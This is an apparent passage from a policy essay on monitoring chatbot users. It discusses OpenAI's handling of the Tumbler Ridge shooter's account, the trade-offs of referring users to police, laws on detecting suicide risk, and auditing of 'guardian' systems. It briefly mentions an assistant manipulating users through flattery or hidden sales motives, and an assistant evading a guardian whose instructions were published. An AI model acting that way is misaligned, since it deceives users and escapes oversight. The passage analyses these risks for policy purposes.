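On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

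In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that staff recommended notifying the police and leadership refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

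This system screened for danger to other people rather than protecting the user's reasoning, but it is the clearest example so far of what can follow a flag. It also shows a weakness of bans, which end the conversation the company was monitoring. The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Nobody knows whether a police referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

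O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack, and it would have referred the account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its automated thresholds.

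OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the resulting process. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban.

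A change in criteria leaves open what to do about old flags. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister said OpenAI would review past cases under the new standard and report any that met it, but that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. Reviewing old flags might identify someone dangerous, but it could also bring police to someone's door over a conversation they had under earlier rules. That risk is another reason to delete flags that reviewers have dismissed.

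The dispute is now over who may see the records. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI gave the second account to the police but refused to share the chat history with the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for details of the shooter's interactions in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review that order. The commissioner wants to know, among other things, whether ChatGPT's replies could have influenced behaviour, which is close to what a guardian assesses.

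A company has legitimate reasons not to give a government someone's private conversations on request, especially when that government is suing it. But the company holds most of the evidence about whether it handled the flag properly. A court or an independent inspector could examine the records without making them public.

### Objections to reporting users

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against making companies report more of what people write to chatbots. He considers regulating what an assistant says very different from requiring a company to monitor its users and report them at a lower threshold. Technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same duty could extend to almost everything anyone writes. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

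A rough calculation supports his caution. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning a serious attack, and that the whole process, including human review, wrongly refers one user in 100,000 each week. Police would receive about 9,000 mistaken referrals a week, and even if the process caught all 90 attackers, only about 1% of referrals would be correct. A mass shooting is so terrible that a 1% chance of one might justify discreetly checking whether someone owns a gun, but it would rarely justify sending armed officers to a frightened person's home.

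Penalties could push companies to report too much. An Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns about combining unclear duties with fines of up to 3% of global revenue. A company would be publicly blamed for missing an attacker, but most of its mistaken reports would never make the news.

A doctor or therapist may also break confidence to prevent serious violence, so absolute privacy isn't the usual standard. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone. A new mother may have unwanted thoughts of harming her baby, which are common and usually don't mean she will act on them. A therapist can find out in a few minutes whether she is likely to, whereas a reviewer has only the transcript.

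People will also be less honest while a guardian is monitoring them if they expect its notes to reach the police. Its records should therefore stay separate from the system that reports threats, except when someone's life is in imminent danger.

### What the law requires

Existing laws require companies to look for suicide risk much more clearly than for manipulation, delusion or dependency.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a company must detect | What it must do |
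|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm expressed by the user | Refer the user to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | In effect, the same | Refer the user, and report yearly from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban in force since February 2025 | Nothing specific | Avoid certain manipulative techniques |
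| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | In force | Nothing | Meet strict conditions before processing health data |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | Suicidal thoughts, or intent to self-harm or seriously harm others | Interrupt and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff |

New York's law requires companion services to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. California's law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so they need some way to detect those thoughts. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue. Both laws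 cover companion chatbots, but it is less clear how far their definitions cover general assistants.

The EU ban comes closest to protecting someone's reasoning. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and neither ban requires a guardian. An assistant that hides that it is trying to sell someone a ruinous investment could well break the first ban, but one that reinforces a user's delusion through flattery may not, because nobody adopted a manipulative technique on purpose.

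European data-protection law may restrict guardians more than the AI Act encourages them. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the EU's highest court held in 2022 that sensitive facts inferred from other data are protected in the same way. The exception for saving someone's life applies only when the person can't consent. A guardian that labels users as possibly delusional would therefore usually need to ask for their consent first. A guardian that records only what the assistant did would raise fewer problems, though the conversations it reads could still contain health data.

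Protection in the United States is patchier. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data.

Canada's bill would go furthest, but it isn't law. The committee studying it will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Besides the duty to interrupt, the bill would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot uses "manipulative engagement techniques" to build an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. A company could meet this second duty by training its chatbot better, without a guardian.

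The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* emphasises that services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. But an assistant can interrupt a suicidal user only if some system recognises the risk in what the user has written, so in practice the bill requires monitoring for a short list of dangers. An immediate interruption also treats someone who mentions a passing suicidal thought from years ago much like someone with a plan for tonight, unless the company's classifier can tell them apart.

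The bill gives chatbot users less protection against overcautious measures than it gives social media users. Social media services must reduce harmful content, but they don't have to use measures that unreasonably limit expression, and the Commission must consider whether their measures discriminate. The matching duty for chatbots has neither provision. This gap matters because a guardian may flag some religious or political groups more than others. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression, equality and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

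Lawsuits may affect companies sooner than new laws do. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, and so have several victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families, according to The Canadian Press. If the province wins on its claim that OpenAI's leadership overruled its staff, companies will have a stronger reason to tell the police about users who seem dangerous. But it might do little to make them look for delusion or dependency, which the New York and California laws don't require them to detect either.

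### Rules for the guardian itself

A guardian's operator should publish what it looks for, what happens after a flag and how often it is wrong. Geist proposes that companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and report each year how many disclosures they make to governments and police. Bill C-34 would similarly require chatbot companies to publish any criteria they use for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies notified, although they could withhold trade secrets. The Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify. Publishing a guardian's exact instructions would help a dishonest broker's assistant evade it, so the operator could give the instructions to auditors and publish the categories and error rates.

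Schuler adds OpenMedia's demand that companies assess how each safety measure affects privacy and expression, and that the regulator give written reasons when it judges those measures. These requirements would suit guardians well. Without them, the easiest way for a company to look safe is to monitor and restrict more.

Outside auditors need to see conversations as well as totals. Bill C-34 would let accredited researchers request some of the data behind a company's safety plan, but not the conversations themselves. Researchers could learn that the number of flags had doubled, but not whether the flags were correct. Auditors could estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points by reading a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, either with users' permission or under strict confidentiality.

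Missed cases are much harder to audit. In the earlier example with a million users, 284 of the roughly 948,000 people the guardian didn't flag had a real problem. A sample of 1,000 unflagged users would probably contain none of them, and even a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 30. Auditors could instead test the guardian on conversations from people who later reported harm, as long as they don't treat those people as typical.

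Users also need a way to challenge flags that don't lead to a ban. OpenAI's appeals cover enforcement decisions, but a mistaken safety note might change the assistant's replies without such a decision. Bill C-34's reporting tool would let users report a chatbot that failed to respond to a crisis, but not one that interrupted them by mistake, although they could complain to a contact person. A useful appeal would let the user see the flag, have a person reconsider it, and delete it from every system that received it. Someone in a delusional spiral may appeal against a correct flag, so an emergency response could continue during the review.

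The operator should never use a guardian's records for advertising. The records could identify people who are lonely, suggestible and awake late at night. Anyone selling loans or miracle cures would want that list, and a provider could use it to find the customers least likely to leave. The ban should also bind any buyer of the company, because otherwise a buyer could discard it, even if the original operator was a charity that had promised to keep it.

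A complete ban on training is harder to defend, because developers need examples of real mistakes to improve both the guardian and the assistant. They could ask users for permission to use particular conversations, then remove identifying details and keep the results away from teams that work on engagement. Users who refuse should get the same protection as those who agree.
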